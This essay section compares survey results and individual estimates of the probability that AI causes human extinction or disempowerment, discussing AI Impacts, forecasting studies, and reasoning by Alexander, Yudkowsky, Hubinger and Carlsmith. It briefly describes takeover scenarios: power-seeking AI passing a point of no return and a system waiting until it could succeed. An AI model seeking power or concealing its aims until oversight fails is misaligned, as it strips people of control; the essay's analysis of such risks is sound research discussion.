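### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading conferences or journals. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

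The next edition of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 replies went into the analysis. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less than they used to.

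In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the narrower question of how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues summarise the results. The participants included 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median answer |
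|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The researchers' median doubled in 14 months, but their views changed much less. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a small shift can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of those who answered this question gave at least a 10% chance. In the later edition, 51% did so across all three versions of the question. The average, which is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

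The wording of the question may also affect the estimates. In 2023 another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and 51% of them gave at least 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

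Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already expect doom. If many sceptics refused for this reason, the results would be too high. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they compared had replied at similar rates, but people who replied could still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

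Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard almost the same question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, who could name any worry they liked. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that most are not concerned about it. A researcher could still think a disaster has a 5% chance and worry more about false information or job losses.

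The 2023 survey also hints at which premise researchers doubt. It listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median rating below an even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on this behaviour.

### The same number for different events

Estimates of 10% can refer to very different disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. It also reports a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts, but theirs is the chance that AI causes over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina would pass the $100 billion threshold.

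In the same expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power, at 23.5%. Either can be disastrous even if every AI does what its user wants.

The difference between extinction and disempowerment also affects individual estimates. Scott Alexander usually puts the chance of doom at 20%, and he explained this figure in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He starts from a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently limited in some other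 way, such as by a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. The combined chance is about 44%, so his estimate depends heavily on which outcomes count as doom.

### Which premises people weigh differently

Alexander mostly takes it for granted that AI will eventually become powerful enough to take over, but he is uncertain about its goals. If companies did only as much safety work as normal business incentives encourage, he would put the chance of AIs that want to eliminate people at 50%. He lowers this to 20% because companies do more than that, and because AIs might help solve the problem before they become that powerful.

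He also thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in time. Multiplying his 20% by the remaining 60% would give 12%, but he keeps his estimate near 20%, partly because a pause might only delay the danger. He admits he may also be attached to the number.

Yudkowsky and Soares give nearly the highest estimates possible. According to *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of their book, they think people would lose to a superintelligence about as surely as they lose to a strong chess program, and they are almost certain that current methods would give it the wrong goals. But their claim applies only if somebody builds one. A reader who put the risk in that case at 95%, and saw an even chance that governments would permanently ban superintelligence, would put the overall risk at about 48%. The review puts the chance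 that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Carlsmith's last four premises multiply to just under 10%, so his original numbers give a lower figure than Hubinger's even if companies are certain to build the necessary systems this decade. Carlsmith's figure also includes outcomes in which people survive but lose power. Hubinger must therefore think some of the later steps are much more likely, unless he is including other causes, such as people using AI to make weapons.

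Jerry Kaplan, who blamed the Hugging Face attack on a badly designed test, told Mounk that he considers extinction about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. He has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, but he denies that it has independent goals and thinks the fear comes mainly from science fiction. Carlsmith's argument, however, requires only a system that carries out plans, and a person could supply its objective.

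In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) collects estimates from people who have worked at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% but doesn't say by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Readers can't rank these figures without first deciding how likely that condition is.

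### Checking the numbers

There are no past cases of superintelligence to check these estimates against, and waiting would help test only some of them. If people are still alive in 2100, the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% will both look sensible, since they implied a 97% and a 99.6% chance of survival. An estimate of 90% is much easier to test. If somebody built a superintelligence and people kept control of it for decades, that outcome would be nearly ten times as likely on the experts' estimate as on the 90% estimate.

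Estimates without numbers are even harder to check. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. That phrase could mean 2% or 40%. Christiano's estimate was 10–20% in a list published by Astral Codex Ten (2023).

The premise about what AI can do is the easiest to test. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast METR's measure of task length at the end of the year, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. Anyone can score these forecasts in January 2027. But someone could forecast these results well and still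 be wrong about what goals AI will have or whether people could stop it.

People could also observe some of the events that would come before a catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that AI systems seeking power will cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Alexander sees a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, a disaster or near-disaster will frighten people about AI as much as the attacks of September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. Such an event would be strong evidence that the danger was real, but its absence would be weaker evidence against the danger, since a system could be waiting until it was likely to succeed.

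AI systems can't provide an independent check either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their answers clustered around 10%. The models learned from human writing, in which 10% is already a common answer, so they are probably repeating what people have said.
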